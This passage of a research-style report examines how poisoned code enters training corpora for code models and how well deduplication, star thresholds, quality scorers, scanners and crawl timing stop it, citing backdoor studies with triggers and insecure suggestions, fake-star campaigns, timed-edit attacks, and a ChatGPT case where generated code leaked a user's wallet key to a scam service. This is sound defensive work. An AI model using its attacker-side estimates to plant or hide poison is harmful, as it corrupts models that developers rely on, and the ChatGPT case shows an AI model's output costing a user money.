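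A poisoned passage in such a corpus can therefore appear in many training documents even if it entered the project only once. Chopra's closest measurement is of harmless code, the bug fixes behind the coding-model test SWE-bench. The lines added by a typical fix were still present in 18 later versions of the files it changed, or 24 when other branches were included. Removing the fixed file by its hash would have removed only one version. An auditor who finds a malicious change therefore has to search every later version for the added lines.

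Deduplicating across versions reduces the repetition but may keep the wrong version. In Chopra's test, BigCode's script kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature projects. Chopra had sorted the input by hash, so the choice was effectively random with respect to time. If maintainers reverse a malicious edit, the script may therefore keep the malicious version and discard the repaired one. Keeping the newest member of each group preserved the current version of 94% of files and added very little data, though this helps only if someone has already repaired the file.

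Datasets of individual code changes need different deduplication, because a model has to see successive versions of code to learn how it is edited. According to Chopra, two such datasets were deduplicated by removing identical changes. If a campaign pushed the same edit to thousands of repositories, this step should leave only one copy.

### Does the poison need copies?

Near-identical files are convenient for researchers because few real programs contain the exact situation that an attack targets, and copying a handful is easier than finding hundreds. If an attack worked only because of these copies, ordinary deduplication would be a strong defence.

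Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested this in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*. They fine-tuned CodeGen, the model family used in the earlier attacks, to suggest insecure code when a trigger such as a licence notice appeared. As in TrojanPuzzle, no poisoned file contained the complete insecure code. For their standard set, they copied each of 40 base files per security flaw 210 times with small changes, producing about 8,400 files in all, or 2% of the training set. They acknowledge that removing near-duplicates would counter such an attack.

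They then repeated six successful attacks with poisoned sets that contained almost no near-duplicates. Four still worked, and the model gave the insecure suggestion in 46% to 64% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, compared with 57% to 68% with near-duplicates. The other two attacks became much weaker. One was meant to make programs load untrusted data unsafely, and the other to make them skip a security check on connections. With near-duplicates, these had been the least successful of the six, at 41% and 17%.

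This measure counts every answer, so it is stricter than Aghakhani and colleagues' test, which required only one flawed suggestion in ten. The four attacks still succeeded about half the time or more, but they became less precise, as more prompts without the trigger also produced an insecure suggestion.

Rubel and colleagues doubt that the missing copies explain the whole decline. Their method of making the new files produced unusual combinations of code, which may also have weakened the poison, so the result could understate how well varied poison works.

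The team ran this test only on the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, and only at a poison rate of 2%. At a rate of 0.2%, two of the four attacks had reached just 13% and 32%, even with near-duplicates. So the experiment shows that thousands of dissimilar files can do what thousands of near-copies do, but not that a few hundred can, or that the same would hold in pretraining.

Muhamed and colleagues' results with repeated examples also suggest that copies add little to an attack. If so, removing them weakens the attack less than the drop in file count implies. But nobody has tested this directly by deduplicating one of these poisoned sets with a standard pipeline and retraining the model on what was left.

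### What is left after deduplication

The next table shows the results of applying two of the keep rules to three poisoned sets. The results assume that the software puts all near-copies of a base file in one group and that the group contains no clean files.

| Poisoned set | Files before | One file kept per group | Half of each group kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues: 10 base files, 16 versions each | 160 | 10 | 80 |
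| Rubel and colleagues: 40 base files, 210 versions each | 8,400 | 40 | 4,200 |
| 250 files with no near-copies | 250 | 250 | 250 |

For the two experimental sets, the actual numbers of remaining poisoned files could be lower. The researchers made these files by altering real programs from GitHub, and the unaltered originals would probably be in the corpus too. An original would often be grouped with its altered copies, and a star-based rule would usually keep the original. Keeping one file per group could then leave no poisoned files at all. Missed matches, however, would leave some extra copies.

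Whatever the settings, deduplication keeps at least one member of every group, so at least one poisoned file remains if the whole group is poisoned. It also compares whole files or repositories, so it can miss short passages that recur in otherwise different files. In Chopra's deduplicated snapshot of the 306 repositories, a typical project still had 4.5% of its source code inside passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in its other files. Finding such passages requires a separate search, which some builders of web-text corpora already run.

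Deduplication, like a licence rule, can raise the poison rate. It reduced Tu and colleagues' corpus from about 6.6 billion files to 3.98 billion. If the original corpus had included 250 dissimilar poisoned files, all 250 would have remained, and their share of the corpus would have risen by about two thirds. That could help an attack that has to compete with clean examples, because many of the discarded files are clean.

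A corpus builder can check for signs of poisoning by saving the groups of near-duplicates that deduplication finds, as well as the file it keeps from each. A group of hundreds of near-identical files in new, unstarred repositories may be a popular homework exercise, but a crude poisoning attempt would look the same. The finished corpus doesn't contain this evidence because only one file from the group remains.

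## Whether star thresholds and quality filters keep poison out

250 poisoned files can all get through deduplication if they differ from one another. Corpus builders can still filter by repository popularity or file quality. A star threshold would exclude planted files in unknown repositories, but it also discards a lot of useful code, and people can buy stars. Quality filters are better at removing gibberish than tidy code with a security flaw.

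### What a star threshold costs

Ben Allal and colleagues tested a threshold of five stars while preparing to train SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters. They started with 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript, already deduplicated and filtered with simple rules. They trained one model on all of it and another only on files from repositories with at least five stars.

The threshold removed 69% of the data. Raising it to ten stars would have removed only another 5%, so most of the loss comes from excluding repositories with hardly any stars.

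The table shows how the scores changed. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks, and their scores are the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of 100 attempts. In the last test, the model had to reproduce a missing line of code exactly.

| Language | Data before | Data after | HumanEval | MBPP | Missing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 36% to 31% | 67% to 63% | 42% to 37% |
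| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 35% to 30% | 54% to 49% | 64% to 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 33% to 30% | 64% to 59% | 61% to 57% |

The starred dataset's smaller size could explain part of the drop, because both models trained on 118 billion tokens and the one with less data repeated it more often. But that model's HumanEval score fell behind early in training, and Ben Allal and colleagues conclude that data quality also contributed to the drop. The model did slightly better on one other test, writing descriptions of Python functions, perhaps because the starred data contained a larger share of Python.

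This is one experiment with a small model, but it gives builders a reason to avoid thresholds, since filtering removed two thirds of the data and made the model worse. Any planted files that pass a threshold also make up a larger share of the remaining data, here about three times their original share. A licence rule has the same kind of effect.

### Where recent corpora use stars

Several large corpora from 2025 and 2026 rely little on stars for collecting ordinary source files. The Stack v3 includes original repositories with no stars, and Tu and colleagues use stars to choose between near-copies. The ten-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM* applies only to the team's own crawl.

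*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes selecting repositories by their structure instead. The team kept a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file in the same repository, or 10% for Ruby, where such imports are harder to detect. This rule would exclude a repository of unrelated poisoned files, but not an altered copy of a real project, because its files import each other as they do in the original.

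Strict thresholds are more common for smaller, specialised datasets. *Seed-Coder* describes 74 million commits collected from 140,000 repositories that each had at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. It lists no such conditions for the ordinary source files, which supplied about a trillion tokens, ten times as many as the commits.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a training set of pull requests with two parts. One comes from the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. The other supplies 61% of the tokens. It is limited to Python but draws on about 740,000 repositories, so it must include far less popular projects. Even a team that starts with the most popular projects may need less popular ones to get enough data.

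### How far stars can be trusted

A star threshold is only as reliable as the star counts it uses. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that starred many of the same repositories, each within a 30-day period.

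Innocent users can match either pattern, so the researchers added a stricter test for repositories. They counted a repository as having had a fake-star campaign only if it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month and these made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than 10% of all its stars.

The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars given in a month, but they were concentrated in relatively few repositories. In July 2024, 3,499 of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars (16.66%) had a campaign.

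Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, so the researchers checked their method indirectly. It detected 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other investigators had documented. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Most detections therefore look correct, although some may be mistaken.

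The disappearances also limit the danger to training sets, because a crawler can't copy a repository that is gone. Only 1,783 of the 18,617 repositories remained in January 2025, and about 30% of these were spam or phishing. Most of the others were AI projects, blockchain projects, tools or tutorials, whose owners may have wanted to look popular. A history of fake stars is a reason to inspect a repository, but it doesn't show that the code is harmful.

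Only 78 of the repositories with campaigns reached GitHub Trending, a page that lists currently popular projects, though the archive the researchers used covers just five programming languages. He et al. take this as a sign that GitHub's ranking method screens out most superficial popularity. But corpus builders usually apply their thresholds to the plain star count, so a repository can pass without appearing on Trending.

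Fake stars also attracted few real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars, and the longer-term association was negative. This matters to someone who wants people to use the repository, but fake stars alone can get a repository past a star threshold.

The study provides little evidence about the low thresholds some builders use. It excluded repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so it can't show how many use fake stars to reach five or ten. It is more informative about a threshold of 100.

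The study also doesn't show that anyone has bought stars to get code into a training set. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an attacker could inflate a repository's stars and forks until developers collected it as a popular project. Its attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time on average with 2% of the data poisoned, but they didn't test that assumption because, as in most such experiments, the poison was already in the training set at the start.

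Builders who filter by popularity can make it harder to fake. Seed-Coder's requirement of 100 days of maintenance would exclude most known repositories with fake stars. Its fork requirement helps less, because He and colleagues found a group of accounts that they believe belong to sellers of both stars and forks. Those accounts rarely commented or opened pull requests, so comments and pull requests may be better signs of real interest.

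The date of the star count also matters. He et al. found malicious repositories that were still online but had lost all their stars, perhaps because GitHub had deleted the fake accounts. A builder who checks the current count would not include the removed stars, but one who adds up old starring records would.

None of these checks would stop an attacker who hijacks an established project, because its stars are real.

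### Rules about the form of a file

Most quality filters start with simple measurements of the text. Before testing a star threshold, Ben Allal and colleagues filtered files by line length and by the share of letters and digits. These rules remove data tables, compressed code and other material that programmers seldom write by hand.

The team also tested a rule based on characters per token. Tokenizers split common words and code into long tokens and unfamiliar strings into short ones, so a file with few characters per token is likely to contain a lot of random-looking text. The rule dropped Python files below 2.5 characters per token, JavaScript files below 2.6 and Java files below 2.9, which removed about 4% to 5% of the data.

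A rule like this is good at catching gibberish. Random symbols from many alphabets use far more tokens than ordinary code of the same length, so a file made mostly of them would fall well below the limit. The rule is less likely to catch a short strange passage in a long normal file, because it measures the average over the whole file.

Another rule dropped files whose ratio of comment text to code was below 1% or above 80%, which removed 20% of the data by volume. The model trained on the rest was slightly better at most of the programming tasks, so the team used this rule for the final SantaCoder. The rule offers little protection against the Covert attack, which hid insecure code in documentation text, because a file exceeds the upper limit only if it has almost as much comment text as code.

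*State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a longer list of measurements, which Infosys, an IT services company, used to sort The Stack v2 into high, medium and low quality. They include the share of text inside quotation marks, the amount of encoded data and the number of leftover debugging statements. Some malware would score badly because malware writers often hide instructions in long encoded strings. The team also checked that code was syntactically valid and ran some of it to see whether it behaved plausibly.

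An insecure setting can pass all of these tests. In a Quillbase file from the earlier example, turning off encryption may change only one word. The lines stay about the same length, the comments don't change, and the program still runs.

Another routine cleaning step can disrupt poison by accident. To protect privacy, Ben Allal and colleagues replaced e-mail addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network) and secret keys. Their software detected more than 80% of the IP addresses in a test set and replaced each with one of five random addresses. If a poisoned file taught a model to contact the attacker's server by its IP address, this step would usually break the attack. It wouldn't affect poison that contained no e-mail addresses, IP addresses or keys.

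The same step makes later audits harder, because an auditor who searches a finished corpus for the exact hash of a known malicious file could miss an altered copy. The step altered 1.04 million of the 15.1 million Python files, or about 7%. Tu and colleagues also alter files, repairing some before deciding whether to keep them.

### Scores from a language model

Fixed rules can't easily judge whether code is clear or useful, so some teams have a language model score each file. The Seed-Coder team asked DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a large general-purpose model, to rate 222,066 files from 0 to 10 on four qualities:

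- readability, including comments, naming and formatting
- modularity, meaning short functions with distinct purposes
- clarity, including little repetition or leftover debugging code
- reusability, including freedom from errors and complete functionality

Files were to be rated zero if they were mostly configuration or data, had almost no logic, or were automatically generated. The team then trained a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to imitate the ratings. They used it to score the entire collection and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth.

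The rating instructions don't mention security. The closest criterion is the absence of "syntax or logical errors", and a program that runs correctly with encryption switched off has neither. A poisoned file with good comments and short functions should therefore score well.

The small model's ratings differed from the larger model's by an average of 0.91 points on 1,178 test files, so it would put some files on the wrong side of any cut-off. The test doesn't show how either model would rate poisoned code.

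Even a quality filter that scored every file correctly would keep most planted files of ordinary quality. If it dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of the dataset, about 225 of 250 such files would remain. Tidier files would survive more often, and an attacker can generate them cheaply with a language model.

Seed-Coder's scorer might still remove some malicious files for reasons unrelated to the malicious code. OpenSourceMalware found most of the PolinRider infections in configuration files, which the scorer may reject because they contain little program logic.

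Graf and colleagues compared planted and genuine text directly, though with web pages rather than code. They replaced the reader comments on web pages with planted claims, then ran both versions through the filters used for Dolma 3, a later version of the Dolma corpus. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of the originals, and the researchers found that the planted comments had no significant effect on filtering.

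The pass rates were low mostly because many pages failed the filters with or without planted text. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly revise planted comments using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments didn't pass significantly more often. The 5.5% figure is probably too low an estimate for planted code, because an attacker who publishes a source file controls all of it, while one who adds a comment can't improve the rest of the page.

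### Malware and vulnerability scanners

A malware scanner compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious programs. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes scanning source code, pull requests and other material with ClamAV, an open-source scanner. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. The earlier Stack was cleaned less completely; Kocetkov and colleagues list the removal of "initially flagged malicious files (not exhaustive)" among the changes in version 1.2.

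The 59,442 removals are neither a count of poisoned files nor a reliable count of malware. Some may have been false alarms, even though the team left out signatures known to cause many of them, and leaving those out may have let some malware through. The scan also used signatures from November 2023, so it could easily have missed malware that researchers identified later. Still, a small percentage of a corpus this large can be many files. The removals were only 0.009% of the corpus, but that is nearly 240 times the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

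A malware scanner is unlikely to detect a Quillbase file, because the program does what its description promises, but insecurely. The right tool is a vulnerability scanner, which looks for unsafe programming practices such as weak encryption or a missing security check. Neither SantaCoder's filters nor Seed-Coder's scorer includes such a scan.

Vulnerability scanners can't distinguish planted flaws from ordinary mistakes. In the 614,901 files that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, one type of insecure code appeared 504 times without any attacker. At that rate, a corpus of 300 million files would contain about 246,000 examples. If an attacker planted another 160, a perfect scanner would find them all, but an auditor reviewing the results would see about 1,500 ordinary mistakes for every planted one.

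A builder could instead delete everything the scanner flags. In this example, that would remove less than 0.1% of the corpus, and the model would also have fewer accidental mistakes to imitate. The builder would lose more data if the scanner covered more unsafe practices or raised more false alarms. Some of the deleted files would be tests or lessons about security, which could help a model learn to recognise flaws.

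A test of software that detects secret keys, such as passwords for online services, shows how hard it is to catch everything without false alarms. Ben Allal and colleagues ran the software on 400 files that people had already checked. Nearly 80% of its detections were correct, but it found only slightly more than half of the keys. Settings that found more keys also produced more false alarms. Scanning for vulnerabilities is probably harder, because whether code is safe often depends on how the rest of the program uses it.

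Attackers can also design poison to evade scanners, as Yan and colleagues did. TrojanPuzzle leaves no complete flaw in any single file, so a scanner that examines files one at a time cannot find one.

### Searching for the trigger

Li and colleagues proposed CodeDetector, a filter designed specifically to detect poison. It uses a model to measure how strongly each token in an example affects the output, then tests which of the most influential tokens clearly make the model perform worse. It treats those tokens as possible triggers and removes every example that contains one.

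In the best case, the method found all the poisoned examples. The tests covered only three narrow tasks: finding defects, recognising copied code and repairing faults. Applying the method to a pretraining corpus would be much more expensive, because it would mean training a suitable model and running it over billions of files. The method also works best on unusual triggers. If the trigger were the name of a popular library, removing every file that contained it would delete large numbers of clean files.

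### Rewriting files before training

Some developers have a language model rewrite documents to improve them before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison, using the four kinds that Zhang and colleagues studied. They inserted each kind into more than 250 web documents that had already passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased every document one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

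| Type of poison | Documents | What the researchers looked for | Share in which it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 310 | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

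At these rates, rewriting would leave about three of 250 gibberish documents but 163 of 250 planted claims. The paraphrasing model was asked to write good English, so it usually dropped random symbols and kept statements that made sense. It also kept most of the harmful answers but seldom the trigger meant to set them off. These documents could still teach a model something harmful, but not a backdoor that depends on the missing trigger.

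The results may not carry over to code. A meaningless phrase in a comment could easily disappear when a model rewrites a program, but a library's name usually has to stay for the program to work, so Quillbase would probably survive as a trigger. The insecure setting might be removed, especially if the developer asked the model to fix security problems during the rewrite.

Rewriting protects a model only if the developer discards the originals. The German and English model described earlier trained on both the original repository code and rewritten versions, so any poison in the originals would have reached it unchanged.

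## How crawl dates, deletions and old versions change the odds

A planted file that could pass every filter still misses the training set if it is offline when the builder makes a copy. A copy made while the file is online preserves it even if GitHub later deletes it.

### When the builders made their copies

| Corpus | When the copying took place | Published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | November 2021 to June 2022 | November 2022 | 5 to 12 months |
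| Dolma | Reused The Stack | 2024 | At least 18 months |
| The Stack v2 | By September 6, 2023, often earlier | February 2024 | At least 5 months |
| The Stack v3 | Finished August 7, 2025 | 2026 | At least 4 months |

Kocetkov and colleagues could download only about 62% of the repositories on their GH Archive list for the first version of The Stack. GH Archive records GitHub events every hour but stores none of the files, as *World of Code* (2020) explains. A repository created in 2018 and deleted a month later was therefore on the list, but its code could no longer be downloaded. The list ended in March 2022, so it didn't include repositories whose first public activity came in April, although the downloads continued until June.

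The date that documentation gives for a dataset's code can be later than the date the code was downloaded. Soldaini and colleagues date the raw code in Dolma to March 2023, but it came from The Stack, whose builders had finished downloading nine months earlier. March 2023 is probably when the Dolma team obtained its copy. If so, a repository created in late 2022 isn't in Dolma's code, even if it was online in March 2023.

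### The chance of being online at the right moment

Suppose a dataset builder copies each repository once, at a random moment in a period of T days, and a planted repository is online for d of those days. The chance that the builder copies the planted repository is d/T. This holds even though a full crawl of GitHub takes months, because the crawler copies any one repository at a single moment.

He et al. found that 83.9% of repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days. A repository that is online for ten days has a 2.7% chance of being up when a single crawl takes place at a random time of year.

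| Days online | One copy in 30 days | One copy in 90 days | One copy in 365 days | One copy in 700 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 11% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 100% | 33% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 49% | 26% |
| 365 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The last column is roughly the time between the snapshots for The Stack v2 and The Stack v3.

These percentages can replace s, the share of repositories still available to the crawler, in the earlier estimate of how many repositories an attacker needs. With at most 50 files collected from each repository and half of the repositories still available, the attacker needed an average of 10 repositories to get 250 files collected. If each repository has only a 2.7% chance of being available, the attacker needs an average of 183.

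The ten-day figure is a poor guide to planted repositories. He et al. measured the time from a repository's first logged event to its last, and a repository can sit idle for weeks before GitHub removes it. They infer that most of the deleted repositories were phishing lures, and phishing victims complain. A repository that teaches a model to leave encryption off doesn't harm people who only download it for training, so there may be no complaint. It could stay online for years, and every full crawl in that time would find it. The calculation is more useful for malware that ends up in a training set by accident than for deliberate poisoning by an attacker who can wait.

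### Archives that keep what GitHub deletes

Software Heritage, the archive behind The Stack v2, visits repositories periodically and stores the state of each as its crawler found it (Pietri, Spinellis and Zacchiroli, 2020, *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset*). People can use the archive to restore a repository that has vanished or been tampered with, provided the crawler reached it in time (*Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, 2024). A planted repository can therefore end up in a corpus even if it is no longer online when a builder assembles the corpus, as long as it was online during one of the archive's visits.

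It is hard to tell how often those visits happen. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) describes the archive's copy of GitHub as constantly updated but gives no average interval. The number of stored states is a rough clue. In February 2018 the archive held 49.9 million distinct states from 46.4 million sources, most of them repositories. By 2023 it held 200 million from 189 million, according to *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem*. Both work out to about 1.1 states per source. This ratio understates the number of visits, because a visit that finds nothing new adds no state, and identical repositories share one. Still, the archive probably holds only one state of most repositories.

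The visits aren't entirely random either. *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019) describes a feature that lets users ask the archive to add or update a repository.

Repeated visits raise the odds considerably when the archive keeps everything it finds. If n visits fall at independent random moments in T days, the chance that at least one of them catches the repository is:

1 − (1 − d/T)^n

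With twelve visits a year, a repository online for ten days has a 28% chance of being archived, about ten times the chance with one visit. If the visits are evenly spaced, the chance is 33%.

Soldaini and colleagues built the web part of Dolma from 25 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023, about one every six weeks. If each snapshot had covered every page, a page online for ten days would have had roughly a one in five chance of appearing in at least one. The real chance is lower, because no crawl reaches the whole web.

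The little direct evidence available suggests that archives miss most short-lived repositories. He et al. found only a small portion of the deleted repositories with fake stars in World of Code, a large research archive. The repositories may have been deleted before the archive could copy them, or the archive may have missed them because of how it discovers new projects.

An archive's effect also depends on which stored version a corpus builder uses. The Stack v2 used the latest one. If a maintainer removes a malicious file and the archive crawls the repository again, the clean version becomes the latest. If GitHub deletes the whole repository, the archive can't save a newer version, so the malicious one remains the latest. Deletion is the usual response to malware, and it protects people who would have downloaded the repository, but a corpus builder can still get the malicious version from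 the archive.

Corpora built from full histories also keep files that maintainers deleted themselves. Of the 19 copies' worth of text that Chopra found in a typical history, 13 came from files that still exist, so roughly a third belonged to deleted files. Deleting a poisoned file from the current version of a project therefore doesn't remove it from such a corpus.

### Files that change after somebody lists them

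The best-known study of timing, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), concerns images and encyclopaedia articles, but part of it applies to code. It examines ten image datasets whose creators published lists of web addresses instead of the pictures. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the pictures, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the creator and the later user see different content.

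For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M. Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and by the day it was released, domains holding 0.1% of its images were for sale for less than $1,000 in total.

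The researchers bought a few of these domains and served error messages instead of poisoned content. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

The prices don't apply to code, because code corpora mostly come from GitHub or an archive and there are no expired domains to buy. But a repository can still change between listing and downloading. If a builder checks its licence, stars and contents in January and downloads it in June, the owner can replace every file in between. This matters most when somebody has relied on the earlier check. For the first version of The Stack, nobody had inspected the files when their repositories were listed, so there was no earlier check for a later change to undermine.

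Recorded file hashes close this gap. The builder computes a hash of each file when checking it and publishes the hash with the list. A later user downloads the file, recomputes the hash and discards the file if the hashes differ. The Stack v2 works much like this. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes releasing Software Heritage identifiers for the source files, which the archive computes from the files' content. An attacker who later alters the repository on GitHub can't change what the identifier refers to.

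For images, this protection excludes many files that may be harmless. Carlini and colleagues compared an original copy of CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, with what was online in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still there, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A user who required matching hashes would have lost the other 1.8 million, even though resizing an image is enough to change its hash. A code archive avoids this loss because it stores the original file and doesn't depend on the owner to keep it online.

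Hashes only help people who check them. Two of the older image datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the third-party download tools ignored them. Users also have to check a code file before privacy cleaning alters it. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the dataset builder recorded the hash, so a file that was already poisoned will still match.

### Edits timed to a scheduled copy

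The 6.5% figure for Wikipedia that Zhang and colleagues relied on comes from Carlini and colleagues' second attack. Wikipedia published a complete copy of its English articles twice a month, starting on known dates and copying the articles in a predictable order. The researchers could usually estimate when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. Editors normally undo vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the reversals in the study took more than an hour. An attacker who edited an article shortly before it was copied would therefore sometimes get the edit into the permanent copy, even if an editor soon removed it from the live site.

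Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that at least 6.5% of an attacker's edits would have reached the copy of English Wikipedia if the attacker had tried every article once. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would probably keep an attacker well below these percentages.

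This attack depends on knowing the crawl schedule, and the dates given above for the code corpora appeared in papers and documentation only after the crawls. Without advance notice, a brief edit is almost certain to miss. The November campaign described earlier pushed malicious commits to 8,093 repositories and usually reversed them within minutes. If each change had lasted ten minutes and a crawler had copied each repository once at a random time in the year, the expected number of malicious copies would have been about 0.15. A crawl under way that week could have collected more. Builders who crawl repeatedly therefore have good reason not to announce or repeat an exact timetable.

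Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. One was to copy Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so a single malicious edit would have about a 10% chance of being copied (d/T again, here 2.5/24), and the defence would protect about 90% of articles.

The other defence was to wait after making the copy and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Someone building a code dataset could similarly hold a crawl for a few weeks, then check which repositories GitHub had deleted and which changes maintainers had reversed. This would catch malware that people notice, but would do little about an insecure setting in a project that nobody reads.

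### New code and old copies

Waiting to train on newly copied code gives people more time to report malicious repositories, but developers want models that know the current versions of popular libraries. People have had longer to report the malicious repositories in older corpora, and an attacker who starts today cannot add one to a fixed copy from September 2023, provided users verify the files.

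An old copy of a dataset is dangerous because of any malicious code it already contains. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a survey from November 2025, calls The Stack v2 the current industry standard. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) uses it to study what code a model has probably seen, although the snapshot was more than two years old by then. If security researchers had identified a malicious repository in the snapshot in 2024, everyone using the original files would still have it unless somebody had removed it.

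Developers can ask to have their code removed from The Stack v2, whose maintainers update it periodically. *Fingerprinting and Building Large Reproducible Datasets* (2023) notes that Software Heritage sometimes has to delete content after a takedown notice. Both procedures start with a request, which the owner of a planted repository has no reason to make. Anyone who downloaded the corpus before a removal also keeps the old files until they replace their copy.

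### Flaws that somebody has already fixed

Later corrections to ordinary bugs rarely reach a training set. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, searched World of Code, which holds more than 26 billion file versions, for the hashes of the 583 million files in The Stack v2. For a random sample of 1 in 128 files, they checked whether any public project had ever changed that exact file into a newer version.

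Of the files checked, 17.3% had a newer version, which implies about 101 million such files in the whole corpus. Of those, also 17.3% had been changed in a commit whose message suggested a bug fix. So around 3% of the files in the corpus apparently contain bugs that were fixed in a newer version. In a smaller, more heavily deduplicated edition, 10.2% of files had a newer version, and 14.4% of those had a likely bug fix.

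They also searched all 87 million files in that smaller edition for vulnerabilities numbered in a public catalogue. They found 19,944 files with a vulnerability that a newer version of the file fixed, covering 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

The median update dated from June 2020, over three years before the snapshot, so slow release doesn't explain most of the missed updates. The Stack v2 took the latest archived version of each repository, so many of the repairs were presumably in other projects. This happens when a programmer copies a file and doesn't update the copy after the original project fixes it. Copies of a poisoned file made before its maintainer cleaned it up would likewise stay poisoned.

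Keyword searches are a crude way to recognise fixes. Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 of the commits and found three that weren't clearly bug fixes. The search would also have missed fixes whose messages used other words. Separately, a newer version can introduce new bugs.

An auditor could use the same method to look for poison, by flagging every file that some project later repaired for security reasons. It would work for malicious code in a project people use, but a planted repository with no users would probably never get a repair. Its unchanged files wouldn't stand out in The Stack v2, where about 58% of files were first versions that nobody had ever changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that these files see little use and that builders should favour code with a history of changes, though they haven't tested whether unchanged files are worse. Excluding them all would remove more than half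 the corpus, including the student's tide program.

### Why commit dates are weak evidence

All these methods need to establish which version came first, but commit dates can be faked. Git takes the date from the computer of the person making the commit, who can set it to anything. Someone who rewrites a repository's history can also give new content an old date, as the PolinRider malware did. Jahanshahi and Mockus warn that even routine rewriting can hide how one commit followed from another, although it leaves the file hashes unchanged.

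When several projects contained the same file, their study treated the project with the earliest commit date as the file's origin. For about two thirds of such files, that project differed from the origin listed in The Stack v2. Most of the disagreement probably comes from ordinary copying, but a false early date could make an attacker's project look like the source of code it had copied.

Dates recorded by someone other than the owner are better evidence than commit dates. GH Archive has logged public events since February 2011, and Software Heritage records when its crawler captured each state of a repository. If a file's hash appears in an archive visit from 2021, the file existed by then, regardless of its commit dates. A file missing from that visit may still have existed, because the archive may not have visited its repository. Likewise, a repository with commits dated 2019 and no logged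 activity before 2025 may have false dates, or its owner may have kept it private until then.

Commit dates also affect deduplication. Keeping the newest version of each file, which worked well in Chopra's tests on project histories, is only as reliable as the dates used to sort the versions. A builder could sort by the date an archive first recorded each version, but with about one stored state per repository, most versions would have no such date.

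## What has been found in real corpora and deployed models

Deployed models sometimes write code that contains malicious web addresses, and scanners have found malware in released code corpora. Neither finding shows that anyone has backdoored a deployed code model through planted repositories.

### The $2,500 script

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the case using the chat log, which the user later published. ChatGPT's first attempts were harmless. Then the user specified that the script had to buy from pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform with no official API. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the wallet's private key, which gives full control of the money inside, to a service named SolanaApis. The user debugged the script with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes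 of running it, the user had lost everything in the wallet, about $2,500.

SolanaApis was a scam. Its operators had spread documentation for it on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and the developer site Postman. The documentation offered almost exactly what the user had asked for, while the legitimate alternatives took more work to use.

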